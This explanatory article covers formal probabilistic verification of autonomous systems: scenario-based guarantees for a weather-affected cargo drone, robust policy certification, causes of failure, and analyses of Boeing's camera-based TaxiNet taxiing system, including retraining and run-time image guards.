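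The study's text gives 1,000 sampled days for each distribution, but the heading of its results table gives 5,000. Badings's doctoral thesis, *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2025), repeats both numbers. The results are consistent only with 5,000. With that sample size, the lower and upper bounds for evenly mixed weather both imply about 360 failed days, whereas with 1,000 days one would imply roughly 50 failures and the other roughly 95. The code is public as *Experiments for 'Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs'* (2022). Checking 5,000 days took 9.5 minutes on a 32-core computer.

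Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.99% lowers the bound for evenly mixed weather only from 0.911 to 0.906. Where the days came from deserves more attention than the confidence level.

The practical meaning of the 0.906 depends on what the operator does on bad days. If the drone flies every day, the two levels guarantee only that at least 0.906 × 0.9 ≈ 82% of missions succeed. If the operator runs the day's model each morning and grounds the drone when the best policy falls short of 0.9, every flight meets the limit, and the satisfaction probability measures how often the service is available. Up to 34 days a year without deliveries may be tolerable, but a one in ten chance of hitting an obstacle or never arriving probably isn't. The study does not argue for the 0.9 limit, and earlier mentions 0.99 as another possibility.

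A designer also learns less about remedies from these results than from those for the delivery drone, which showed how good the radio link had to be. The count of 360 failed days does not show why they failed. The sampled days contain this information, because each comes with its 900 values. A designer could look for what the failed days have in common, but the study does not report doing so. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) applies the same sampling theory to the search for causes, meaning things that make an outcome more likely.

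### What the drone knows in the morning

Storm computes a separate policy for each sampled day, using that day's weather. In the simulations, the drone flies straight for the target in evenly mixed weather and takes different paths in the other two cases to allow for the stronger wind. The satisfaction probability therefore has the same limitation as the delivery drone's curve. It measures how often a suitable policy exists, but a real drone can pick that policy only if it learns the weather before take-off.

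Badings and colleagues state this assumption openly. Computing a policy in the morning would be quick, but knowing the weather is hard because the model needs all 900 values, including the probabilities that the weather will change later in the day. A wind gauge measures the wind at one place and time, not the probability that a gust will push a drone into the next cell on the far side of the valley. With incomplete information, the share of days on which the drone reaches 0.9 can only be lower, and the bound of 0.906 no longer applies.

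Badings points out that whether it is reasonable to assume the parameters are known depends on the application. If the drone cannot find out their values, the designer needs a single policy for all weather. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) aim to produce such a policy in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*.

### Where the sampled days come from

The bound requires days drawn independently from the distribution of weather that the drone will actually meet. The experiment meets this requirement because the researchers chose the three distributions and a computer drew the days. They suggest that a real operator could use historical weather data, but past days may not be independent of one another, and they may not come from the same distribution as the weather the drone will meet.

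Consecutive days tend to have similar weather, so a month of records contains far fewer than 30 independent days. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends bounds of this general kind to dependent samples. A popular approach divides the data into nearly independent blocks, but according to *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023), this multiplies the number of observations needed by the mixing time, roughly the time a process takes to become nearly independent of its past. If the valley's weather has a mixing time of five days, then 5,000 days of records, or nearly 14 years, are equivalent to about 1,000 independent draws.

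A bound certified in one valley may not hold in another with different weather, or in the same valley in twenty years if the climate changes. In the experiment, an operator who certified the drone in evenly mixed weather could promise success on at least 90.6% of days, but in the valley with more wind towards the north, the true share is at most 83.2%. The drone, the obstacles and the limit of 0.9 are the same in both. The 99.99% confidence does not protect against a change in weather, because it covers only the risk of an unlucky sample.

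An operator who knows how far the weather has shifted can correct the bound. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. The probability that the drone can pass today therefore falls by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the guarantee of 0.906 becomes 0.856. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a correction of the same form for a different sampling method. But someone has to know ρ, and with 900 parameters many small differences can add up to a value close to 1, which leaves no guarantee. Provable guarantees are extremely hard to get without any known connection between the old and new distributions, as *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes about electric vehicles that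 together serve as an energy store.

Some shifts can be repaired by reweighting old data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies software that answers a request only when it is confident enough. When the share of requests outside the software's scope rose to 30%, the precision of the outdated rule for answering fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, although the software then answered fewer than half of the requests. If north winds became more common, a drone operator could similarly give more weight to the north-wind days in the records.

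Reweighting does not work if the same weather has become more dangerous, for example because the drone now carries heavier loads. The weather records don't show this change, so the operator has to collect new data on how the drone flies. Monitoring may take a long time to reveal the change. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time. For a drone that flies once a day, 2,000 checks take five and a half years.

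### The cost of rare events

A bound of 0.906 allows about one bad day in ten, which is far from the levels that aviation uses. Turning the formula for failure-free samples around gives the number of days needed for a stricter claim:

`N = log(1 − β) / log η`, rounded up.

To show at 99.9% confidence that the drone can pass on 99.9% of days, an operator needs 6,905 sampled days with no failures. That is 19 years of daily records, or about 95 years if samples must be five days apart for their weather to be independent. Checking all 6,905 days would take 13 minutes on the computer from the experiment.

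For a satisfaction probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence, N is about 7 billion. A larger computer could shorten the 25 years of computing, but the weather records would have to go back 19 million years. The 10⁻⁹ figure in aviation is a probability per flight hour, not a share of days, so the two are not directly comparable, but no operator could collect this much evidence for either. At 99.9% confidence, N is about 7 divided by the share of bad days that the claim allows, so each extra nine in the satisfaction probability makes the sample ten times larger. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% only triples the number of days.

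An operator could fit a distribution to the existing records and have a computer draw 7 billion days from it. The bound would then be correct for the fitted distribution. But 19 years of records cannot show whether that distribution gives the right probability to a storm that occurs once in a thousand years, and a claim of 1 − 10⁻⁹ depends on such storms.

These numbers apply to rare kinds of day, not to rare accidents on a day whose weather is known. If the day's wind probabilities imply a crash probability of one in a billion, Storm can compute that figure directly, without observing or simulating a crash. Only the part of the problem that the modeller leaves to the distribution requires many samples. An operator worried about storms can therefore model one explicitly, work out the wind at which the drone can no longer pass, and forbid take-off above it, rather than wait for enough storms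 to turn up in a sample.

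## One policy for environments it has not met

The cargo drone could pick the right policy for the day only if it knew 900 probabilities before take-off. To test what happens without that knowledge, Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one day's weather and tried it in another day's weather, drawn from the same distribution. In evenly mixed weather, the probability of success was lower than promised on 75% of the new days. When they recomputed the policy for each new day, this happened on only 0.3%.

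They then tried two ways of using 200 sampled days to find a single policy that the drone could use every day without knowing the weather. The first merges the days into an interval MDP, in which each transition's probability can range from the lowest to the highest value it had on any sampled day. The drone uses the policy that does best when every probability takes its worst value. The second starts with a policy that acts at random and improves it in small steps, each time on the sampled day where it currently does worst. The table shows the results for evenly mixed weather, with 99.999% confidence in each bound.

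| Approach | Guaranteed probability of success | Bound on share of days below it | Measured share, weather unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each day | 0.301 | 0.056 (if the weather is known) | 0.749 |
| One policy, from merged intervals | 0.065 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One policy, improved step by step | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.089 |

Not knowing the weather lowers the drone's guaranteed probability of success by about a third, from 0.301 to 0.195. Merging the intervals lowers it much more, because the worst case again combines winds that are unlikely to occur together.

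A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, yet the policy from the merged intervals fell short on only 1.3% of new days. The bound is so weak because Rickard and colleagues used the same 200 days to choose the policy and to judge it. A bound of this kind weakens with every sampled day that influenced the choice. There are thousands of transitions, so almost every day probably supplies an extreme value for at least one of them.

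*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) avoids this by testing the policy in environments that were not used to choose it. It also drops the assumption that the analyst knows every probability in the sampled environments.

### Violation risk

An environment here means one complete set of conditions, such as one day's weather. The violation risk of a policy is the probability that it performs below its guaranteed level in a newly drawn environment:

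`r(π, g) = P{ θ : J(π, θ) < g }`

In this formula, π is the policy, g is the guaranteed level, θ is a random environment, and J(π, θ) is the policy's performance in that environment, for example its probability of reaching the goal without crashing.

The toy drone with a northern and a southern route shows how violation risk differs from satisfaction probability. Suppose the north has the better radio link on half of days and the south on the rest. If the drone must succeed with probability 0.99, the satisfaction probability is 1, because a suitable route exists every day. But a drone that always flies north succeeds with probability 0.995 when the north has the better link and 0.975 when it doesn't, so its violation risk is 0.5 at a guaranteed level of 0.99. If the operator promises only 0.975, the violation risk is zero.

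An operator who tests a drone outdoors faces two kinds of uncertainty. The test days are only a sample of the days on which the drone will fly, and for each test day the operator can only estimate the true probabilities from a record of what happened, such as 100 lost links in 10,000 crossings. Schnitzer and colleagues account for both kinds in a single guarantee.

### From recorded runs to a worst case

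Most of the benchmarks used 600 sampled environments, 300 to train a policy and the other 300 to verify it. The policy may perform better in the environments it was trained on, so results from those could overstate how well it performs in others.

The researchers recorded up to a million runs in each environment and counted the transitions. If the drone chose to fly north from a certain cell 1,000 times and the wind pushed it east 30 of those times, the estimated probability of that drift is 0.03. They then used a standard statistical formula for proportions to put an interval around each estimate. They wanted 99.99% confidence that all the intervals for one environment were correct at once, so they divided the remaining 0.01% chance of error among the unknown transitions.

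Suppose the toy drone's log for one day shows 10,000 crossings and 100 lost links at each of its five intersections. The estimate of p is 0.01, and this formula gives an interval from 0.0065 to 0.0153. With a million crossings and 10,000 lost links at each intersection, the interval shrinks to between 0.0096 and 0.0104.

The next step is to compute how the policy would perform if every probability took the most harmful value in its interval. For the toy drone with the shorter log, p would be 0.0153 everywhere, and the crash probability would be 0.0076 instead of 0.0050. For larger models, a tool works backwards from the goal as in an ordinary MDP, but uses the worst allowed probabilities in each state. Schnitzer and colleagues added their method to PRISM, a model checker like Storm.

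The result is a lower limit on the policy's true performance in that environment, with at least 99.99% confidence. The guaranteed level is the lowest of the 300 limits.

The training intervals need no such confidence. An error there can only produce a worse policy, and the verification would expose it.

### When some of the intervals are wrong

If the analyst knew all 300 verification environments exactly, the formula for failure-free samples from the previous section would bound the violation risk, with 99% confidence, at

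`1 − 0.01^(1/300) = 0.0152`.

The published bound is 0.027, and the gap comes from the intervals. The limit for each environment is correct with probability 0.9999, so all 300 are correct with probability 0.9999^300 = 0.970. That leaves a 3% chance that at least one limit is wrong, but the whole analysis is allowed to be wrong only 1% of the time.

The theorem avoids this problem by allowing a few of the limits to be too high, without identifying which ones. Suppose at most one is. Then at least one of the two environments where the policy's true performance is lowest has a correct limit, and that limit cannot exceed the second-lowest true performance. The guaranteed level is the lowest of all 300 limits, so it cannot exceed the second-lowest true performance either. The analyst can therefore calculate the risk as if the policy had failed in one environment out of 300.

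Two or more limits are wrong with a probability of only 0.0004, so nearly all of the 1% remains to cover an unlucky sample of environments. The bound ε then solves

`0.0096 = (1 − ε)^300 + 300 × ε × (1 − ε)^299`,

which gives ε = 0.022. Allowing for two wrong limits gives 0.0277, close to the published figure. The published bound is valid, but it seems to be a little more cautious than the theorem requires.

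Requiring higher confidence in the limit for each environment could close most of the gap. If each limit were correct with probability 0.99999, all 300 would be correct with probability 0.997, and the bound would fall to 0.0164. The toy drone's intervals would become only about 11% wider.

### The drone's guarantee

The benchmark drone is a smaller version of the one in the valley. Its model has 4,096 states and 15 parameters, which affect how likely it is to drift off course in different parts of the grid. The researchers drew the parameters from a distribution that they hid from the algorithm.

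The best policy has a guaranteed success probability of 0.7100, and with 99% confidence its violation risk is at most 0.027. Its true success probability in the worst of the sampled environments was 0.7110, so using intervals lowered the guarantee by only 0.001. The policy's success probability fell below 0.7100 in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments.

A measured risk of 0.003 is about what one should expect. If 300 environments set the guaranteed level, a new one has a probability of 1/301, or 0.0033, of being the worst of the 301. The bound of 0.027 is higher because it has to hold with 99% confidence and allow for wrong intervals.

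The guaranteed level itself is poor, since a drone that succeeds with probability 0.71 fails on nearly three missions in ten. That number is the lowest limit that the verification produced, and no regulator chose it. A low violation risk can also mean little by itself. In another benchmark, an exploration vehicle must stay in touch with its controller over two unreliable channels. Two policies for this vehicle have the same risk bound of 0.027, but one has a guaranteed success probability of 0.7767 and the other has 0.0002.

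An operator who accepts more risk can promise a higher level by discarding the worst few verification environments and taking the lowest limit among the rest.

| Environments discarded | Bound on violation risk | Measured violation risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Worst 5 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Worst 10 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

Schnitzer and colleagues present discarding days as a way to leave out unlikely outliers. The promise improves more when the outliers lie further below the rest. Days like the discarded ones can still occur. The higher bound accounts for that, but the operator should find out what those days have in common before flying. The operator should also decide, before seeing the results, how many days to discard.

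The size of the model does not affect the bound. A toy benchmark with seven states has the same bound as the cargo drone. Firewire, a communication protocol, has 80,980 states, about twenty times as many as the drone. Its bound of 0.055 differs from the drone's only because the researchers used 150 verification environments instead of 300. Its measured risk was 0.004, close to the drone's.

Recording the runs is a bigger obstacle in practice. A million flights in each of 300 environments, at one minute per flight, would take about 570 years. The operator would have to simulate nearly all of the flights, and the guarantee would then depend on how realistic the simulated conditions were.

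### Training for the worst day or the worst few percent

The guarantee holds however the operator found the policy. Schnitzer and colleagues found policies both with merged intervals, much as Rickard and colleagues had done, and with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. Merged intervals gave the drone a guaranteed success probability of 0.71, against 0.67 for reinforcement learning. In the seven-state benchmark, where the aim is to reach the end of a chain in as few steps as possible, reinforcement learning did far better, with a guaranteed average of 128 steps against 487 for merged intervals.

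Merged intervals produce a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, which can make the worst case riskier than it needs to be. The toy drone, for example, had a lower worst-case crash probability when it tossed a coin between north and south than when it always flew north. Memory can also help, because a drone on a long route could count its lost links and change course once the count indicates which kind of day it is.

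Reinforcement learning usually aims for the best average across environments, but a policy with a good average can still do terribly in a few of them. Schnitzer and colleagues instead trained the policy to do as well as possible in its worst training environment, which is called a max-min objective. They also described, but did not test, a compromise called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average performance over the worst few percent of environments.

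The two objectives can lead to different policies. Suppose there are 100 training days. Policy A succeeds with probability 0.70 on its worst day and 0.72 on each of its four next-worst days. Policy B succeeds with probability 0.60 on its worst day and 0.90 on each of its four next-worst days. Max-min training selects A, which does better on its worst day. Training for the worst 5% selects B, whose average over its five worst days is 0.84, against 0.716 for A.

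B looks like the better choice unless that one day would be a disaster. With max-min training, a single freak day in the sample can shape the whole policy. CVaR gives that day less weight but still reflects how bad it is, which violation risk and satisfaction probability do not. An operator could report both CVaR and violation risk.

### Getting more from the same runs

In larger models, the interval method divides its allowance for error among more transitions, so each interval gets wider, and the worst case combines all of them. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a model. They run the finished policy many times in each sampled environment and count the successes. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the true probability of success in that environment is at least 0.0001^(1/1000) = 0.991, with 99.99%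 confidence. A similar theorem extends these lower bounds to new environments.

In one test, a robot had to reach its target over one of two slippery bridges. The direct count gave tighter bounds than the interval method from the same number of environments and runs. On a larger grid, the interval method's bounds became much looser, while those from the direct count hardly changed. The direct count also worked for simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied, and whose positions and speeds do not fit into a finite list of states. It also suits a regulator better, because the user first sets the required performance and the theorem then bounds the probability of falling short.

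For tasks without a time limit, the direct method needs a measure of performance that cannot get worse after the recording stops. It can use "the drone reaches the customer", because a run that ends too early counts as a failure, but not "the drone never crashes", because the drone might crash after the recording ends.

More runs in the same environment also can't replace runs in new environments. A thousand flights on one windy day provide almost no information about calm days, however well they measure performance on that day. If a customer wants a guarantee about the outcome of the next flight, rather than the success rate on the next day, a standard bound can use only one flight from each sampled day.

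Engineers who do have a model can use it to narrow the intervals. If the operator knows that the toy drone's link is equally good at all five intersections, they can pool the 50,000 crossings in the shorter log, which narrows the interval for p from 0.0065–0.0153 to 0.0084–0.0119. The 2024 study pooled identical probabilities in this way. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends the idea to probabilities that differ but depend on the same unknowns.

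Their example is a Mars rover that communicates over two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ1 and θ2. The probability that a message gets through is a weighted sum of θ1 and θ2, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose the data show that θ1 is between 0.88 and 0.92, and that the probability is between 0.80 and 0.84 at a place where both channels count equally. These bounds imply that where the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the probability is between 0.728 and 0.816, even if the rover has never been there. A method that treats each place separately could only bound it between 0 and 1.

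After 100,000 recorded runs of a rover model with about 192,000 states, pooling alone put the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared parameters narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, at the same 99.9% confidence and with little extra computing time. The study deals with one unknown environment at a time, so its method would tighten the 300 separate limits in the two-layer guarantee but not reduce the number of environments needed.

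Sometimes no parameter values fit all the intervals. If the model is right, this happens at most 0.1% of the time at that confidence level, so it is good evidence that the model is wrong. The delivery drone's designer, who assumed that the probability of losing the link equals the probability of regaining it, could have caught the mistake this way. If the intervals calculated from the logs were 0.04 to 0.06 for one probability and 0.4 to 0.6 for the other, no single value would fit both, a conflict the designer would miss by considering each interval separately.

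Independence between the parts of a system can also reduce the data needed. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) give the example of a computer network in which each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and that of its neighbours. An engineer can then learn intervals for each machine separately rather than for every combination of working and broken machines. Schnitzer et al. report that this can reduce the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude.

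### What makes failure more likely

To decide what to change, a designer needs more than a violation risk of 0.027. Oura and Ito of Toyota look for the causes of failure in models with uncertain parameters. They call a set of states a cause if reaching any one of them makes failure more likely than it is overall, whatever policy the system follows. Each state in the set must also be reachable without passing through any of the others, which keeps the set small.

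The toy drone's overall crash probability with the good link is 0.0050, but it rises to at least 0.1 once the drone has lost its link at some intersection. If the modeller adds a "link lost" state for each intersection, those states are a cause. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which a better radio was one of the remedies.

The method samples environments, uses a model checker to find the causes in each, and keeps a small collection of sets that covers all the samples. It also gives a lower bound on the probability that each set is a cause in a new environment.

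Oura and Ito tested the method on a robot in a ten-by-ten grid with three obstacles and some forbidden cells. The robot could slip into the forbidden area from above or below, with uncertain probabilities. When slipping was more likely from above, the causes were cells that led to the upper route. When it was more likely from below, they were cells on the lower route. The lower route was more dangerous in only about one environment in six. An analysis that used the average value of each parameter found the causes on the upper route but missed all those on the lower route.

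One of the cells on the upper route was the entrance to a one-way aisle, where the robot could go up but not down. When the researchers made the aisle two-way, the set of causes shrank, presumably because a robot that had entered could now turn back. A designer can act on this kind of result, in this case by changing the building rather than the robot. For the cargo drone, a similar analysis might show that a gap between two obstacles is dangerous in a north wind, and the operator could close that gap to the drone on windy days.

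A state can meet this definition of a cause just because it lies on the way to the hazard. The aisle's entrance was harmless, but it led to a cell from which the robot could slip. Oura and Ito suggest comparing the probability of failure with and without a visit to the flagged states, which would help a designer decide which to deal with first. Their method needs the exact probabilities in each sampled environment, so an operator who has only flight logs could not apply it directly.

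## An aircraft that taxis by camera

In the previous sections, the drone's position was always known, even when the weather was not. An aircraft that steers by camera has to estimate its position from pictures, and a shadow on the tarmac can change the estimate. Boeing developed an experimental system of this kind for a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

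A complete formal model of this system would have to describe everything the camera might see, and nobody knows how to write that description. One group of researchers therefore used a flight simulator to generate the images and searched for conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the line. Another group replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates.

### Describing a runway in code

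Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, also wanted to test runs that began away from the line, so they used a weaker version. Within 10 seconds, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then stay there until the end of the 30-second run:

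`F[0,10] G (distance ≤ 1.5)`

Here F[0,10] means "at some point in the first 10 seconds", and G means "from then on".

They described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In their program, every time of day between 6 am and 6 pm is equally likely. With probability 2/3 there is no rain and any of six cloud types is equally likely. Otherwise it rains, and the program allows only the cloud types that can produce rain. The aircraft starts up to 2,000 metres down the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the line and up to 30 degrees off course.

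A toolkit called VerifAI draws a scene from the program and sends it to the flight simulator X-Plane, which renders the camera images and moves the aircraft. VerifAI then scores the run by the margin by which it met or broke the requirement. For the simple rule "always within 1.5 metres", an aircraft that strays at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to pick the next scenes, for example by drawing more like those that scored worst.

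Random sampling was enough to expose TaxiNet's failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway entirely. These percentages depend on the Scenic program as much as on the network. A pilot would rarely hand over control 8 metres from the line and 30 degrees off course, so the 55.2% figure does not estimate how the system would perform in service and is less useful than the failing runs.

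### Three failures and their causes

Boeing had given the researchers the network without saying which pictures it was trained on, so they could not guess where the training data had gaps. They plotted each run's score against each condition and found three problems.

The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hid both the centre line and the edge markings. That stretch contains 7.5% of the random starts, so it could account for most of the 9.1% of runs that left the runway.

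The last, odder problem was that TaxiNet performed poorly at two or three o'clock on cloudless afternoons, even though the runway was bright and clear. Brightness could not be the cause, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

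To test this explanation, they simulated the same cloudless day twice, once as usual and once with shadows switched off, which nobody could do at a real airport. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared in the second run. Because only the shadows differed, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between failures and the time of day.

To find out which component was at fault, they also repeated the failing runs, giving the controller the true distance and angle instead of TaxiNet's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network needed work rather than the controller.

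An operator could use these results without changing the network. Under dynamic certification, a regulator might allow the system in the late morning, when almost all runs succeeded, and require the pilot to take over before a crossing.

### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues instead retrained the network on new images, keeping the training set the same size. The simplest method drew the images at random from the Scenic program. They also tried a sampling method that spreads the scenes more evenly, and then a modified program that put more of the starts near the crossing.

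| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6%. Training on random or evenly spread scenes also removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds.

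It did not fix the crossing. The modified program therefore raised the share of starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 metres, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%. The retrained aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it typically strayed several metres from the line. It did worse than before on the rest of the runway, which is not surprising because that 60% of the runway now supplied only 15% of the images.

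Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well than adding random scenes. The researchers took the network trained on random scenes, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. The figure rose to 85% with more random scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes that the search had identified as likely failures, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. A designer can use a counterexample to find out what is wrong with a network, but training on it can worsen what the network already does well.

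Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. A search also cannot show that no failures remain. Even if all 4,000 runs had succeeded, the sampling formula used for the cargo drone would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,300 scenes from this Scenic program cause a failure.

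### A table in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, wanted a probability of failure rather than a list of failures. They observed that the controller receives only TaxiNet's estimates, not the camera image, so a model needs to include only how often TaxiNet gives each estimate when the aircraft is in a given position.

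They divided the distance from the centre line into five zones: the centre (within 1.6 metres), left and right (up to 4.8 metres), and far left and far right (up to 8 metres). The heading could be straight (within about 12 degrees), turned left or turned right. This gives 15 combinations. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its answers. The counts for the heading were:

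| True heading | TaxiNet: straight | TaxiNet: left | TaxiNet: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row covers 7,035 images of an aircraft heading straight. Dividing each count by 7,035 gives the probabilities 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. TaxiNet therefore classifies about 30% of these images as showing an aircraft that has turned left. Over the whole table, 69.99% of TaxiNet's headings are correct. In a similar table for distance, 62.39% of its estimates are correct.

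Replacing the camera and the network with these tables makes the system a Markov chain, which the model checker PRISM can analyse. The size of the tables depends on the number of possible answers, not the size of the network, so the same method would work for a network with billions of parameters.

Boeing specified two kinds of failure, based partly on the dimensions of the taxiway. The aircraft must not leave the taxiway, which means straying more than 8 metres from the line, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre. The formulas ask for the probability of each:

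`P=? [ F OffTaxiway ]` and `P=? [ F TurnedTooFar ]`

The question mark appears where a limit would otherwise go. Boeing supplied the figures of 8 metres and 35 degrees, but the analysis includes no agreed limit on the probability of failure.

### Two wrong turns

The first steps of the calculation are simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. TaxiNet puts it in the centre with probability 0.842, to the left with probability 0.010 and to the right with probability 0.148. The controller should go straight, but it will steer right if TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is central and turned left, or that it is left of the line and either straight or turned left. The model treats the distance and heading errors as independent, so the probability of this mistake is

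`0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266`

In the model, one such mistake moves the aircraft into the next zone and turns it to the right. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. In the tables for this new position, the probability of that second mistake is 0.037. Two wrong turns to the right therefore end the run with probability 0.266 × 0.037 = 0.0098, or about one run in a hundred. Errors to the left add almost nothing, because TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft that had turned left.

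PRISM does the same for longer runs, keeping track of every path, and takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The resulting probabilities should not be read as accident rates, because the model of the aircraft is very coarse and a single wrong command can shift its position by a whole zone.

The counts are also only estimates of the true error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool, FACT, to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. FACT first derives an exact formula with the unknown error rates as parameters. It could not analyze more than four steps in two hours, even after the researchers removed every transition that did not occur in the data.

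Removing those transitions treats a count of zero as a probability of zero. If TaxiNet made no such error in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The researchers compared the two versions over three steps, the only case FACT could handle, and found little difference.

Faster software would solve only part of the problem. The sample of 7,035 images makes the 0.304 rate fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.293 to 0.315. But like the cargo drone's bound, the analysis assumes that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi and that those conditions do not change.

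### Rejecting suspicious images

A run-time guard is a check during operation that blocks an action or triggers a safe fallback. For TaxiNet, the researchers used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron values that went with large errors, meaning more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and turned those patterns into rules. One rule combined conditions on a few neurons and matched 755 of the images, all of which TaxiNet had got wrong.

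During operation, the system discards any image that matches a rule and takes another. If too many images in a row fail, it stops or switches to a fail-safe mode. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. Among those, heading accuracy rises from 69.99% to 76%, and distance accuracy from 62.39% to 65.78%. These gains are modest, but the probability of failure falls faster than the error rate because two wrong turns in a row require two errors. In the example above, the probability of failure drops from 0.0098 to 0.0043.

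The cost of the guard is that the aircraft sometimes stops. If each image fails with probability 0.179 and the system allows three attempts, all three fail with probability

`0.179³ = 0.0057`

Over 30 steps, the aircraft would have to stop on about 16% of runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow ten attempts in their model, which reduces this to about one run in a million.

That last figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If a shadow made one image fail, it will still be there a fraction of a second later. Suppose an image fails with probability 0.179 the first time, but with probability 0.9 if the previous one failed. Three attempts then all fail with probability 0.179 × 0.9² = 0.145, which is 25 times as high as before. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.069, instead of 0.00000003. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, an engineer would need sequences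 of images from actual taxi runs, because a table of counts does not record which failures were consecutive.

### Bright and dark

The model assumes throughout that, given the aircraft's position, each error is independent of the one before, as if the lighting changed at random at every step. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and making a separate table for each.

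TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, TaxiNet estimated both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and reported a left turn in 44. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and reported a left turn 621 times. A controller that relies on the dark-image estimates will steer right more often than straight in this situation, and will tend to repeat the mistake at the next step.

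Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Mixed at random at every step | 0.307 |

The mixed model is roughly right on average. If 57% of the images are dark, as the overall accuracy of 69.99% implies, and the light stays the same for the whole run, the average probability of failure is at most 0.33. But the system fails up to 18 times as often in the dark as in the light, and the average hides this difference, as it did for the toy drone in the suburbs and the city centre.

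An airport where it gets dark at four in the afternoon needs different numbers from one near the equator. With separate tables, an operator can reweight the old images to match the local mix of light and dark, as with the cargo drone's wind records. This assumes that dark images from one airport resemble those from another.

When the operator cannot predict the light, Watson and colleagues offer a bound on the probability of failure that holds for any order of bright and dark periods. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position such that, if it holds at the start of a 20-step period, the probability of failure in that period is at most ε, and if the aircraft has not failed by the end, the condition holds again. The probability of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet in changing light, they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.97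 for ten periods, too high to offer much assurance. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the bound for ten periods is 0.096. The researchers advise caution about the absolute figures because the models are so coarse, but the comparison gives a designer a clear reason to keep the system out of the dark or improve how well it works there.

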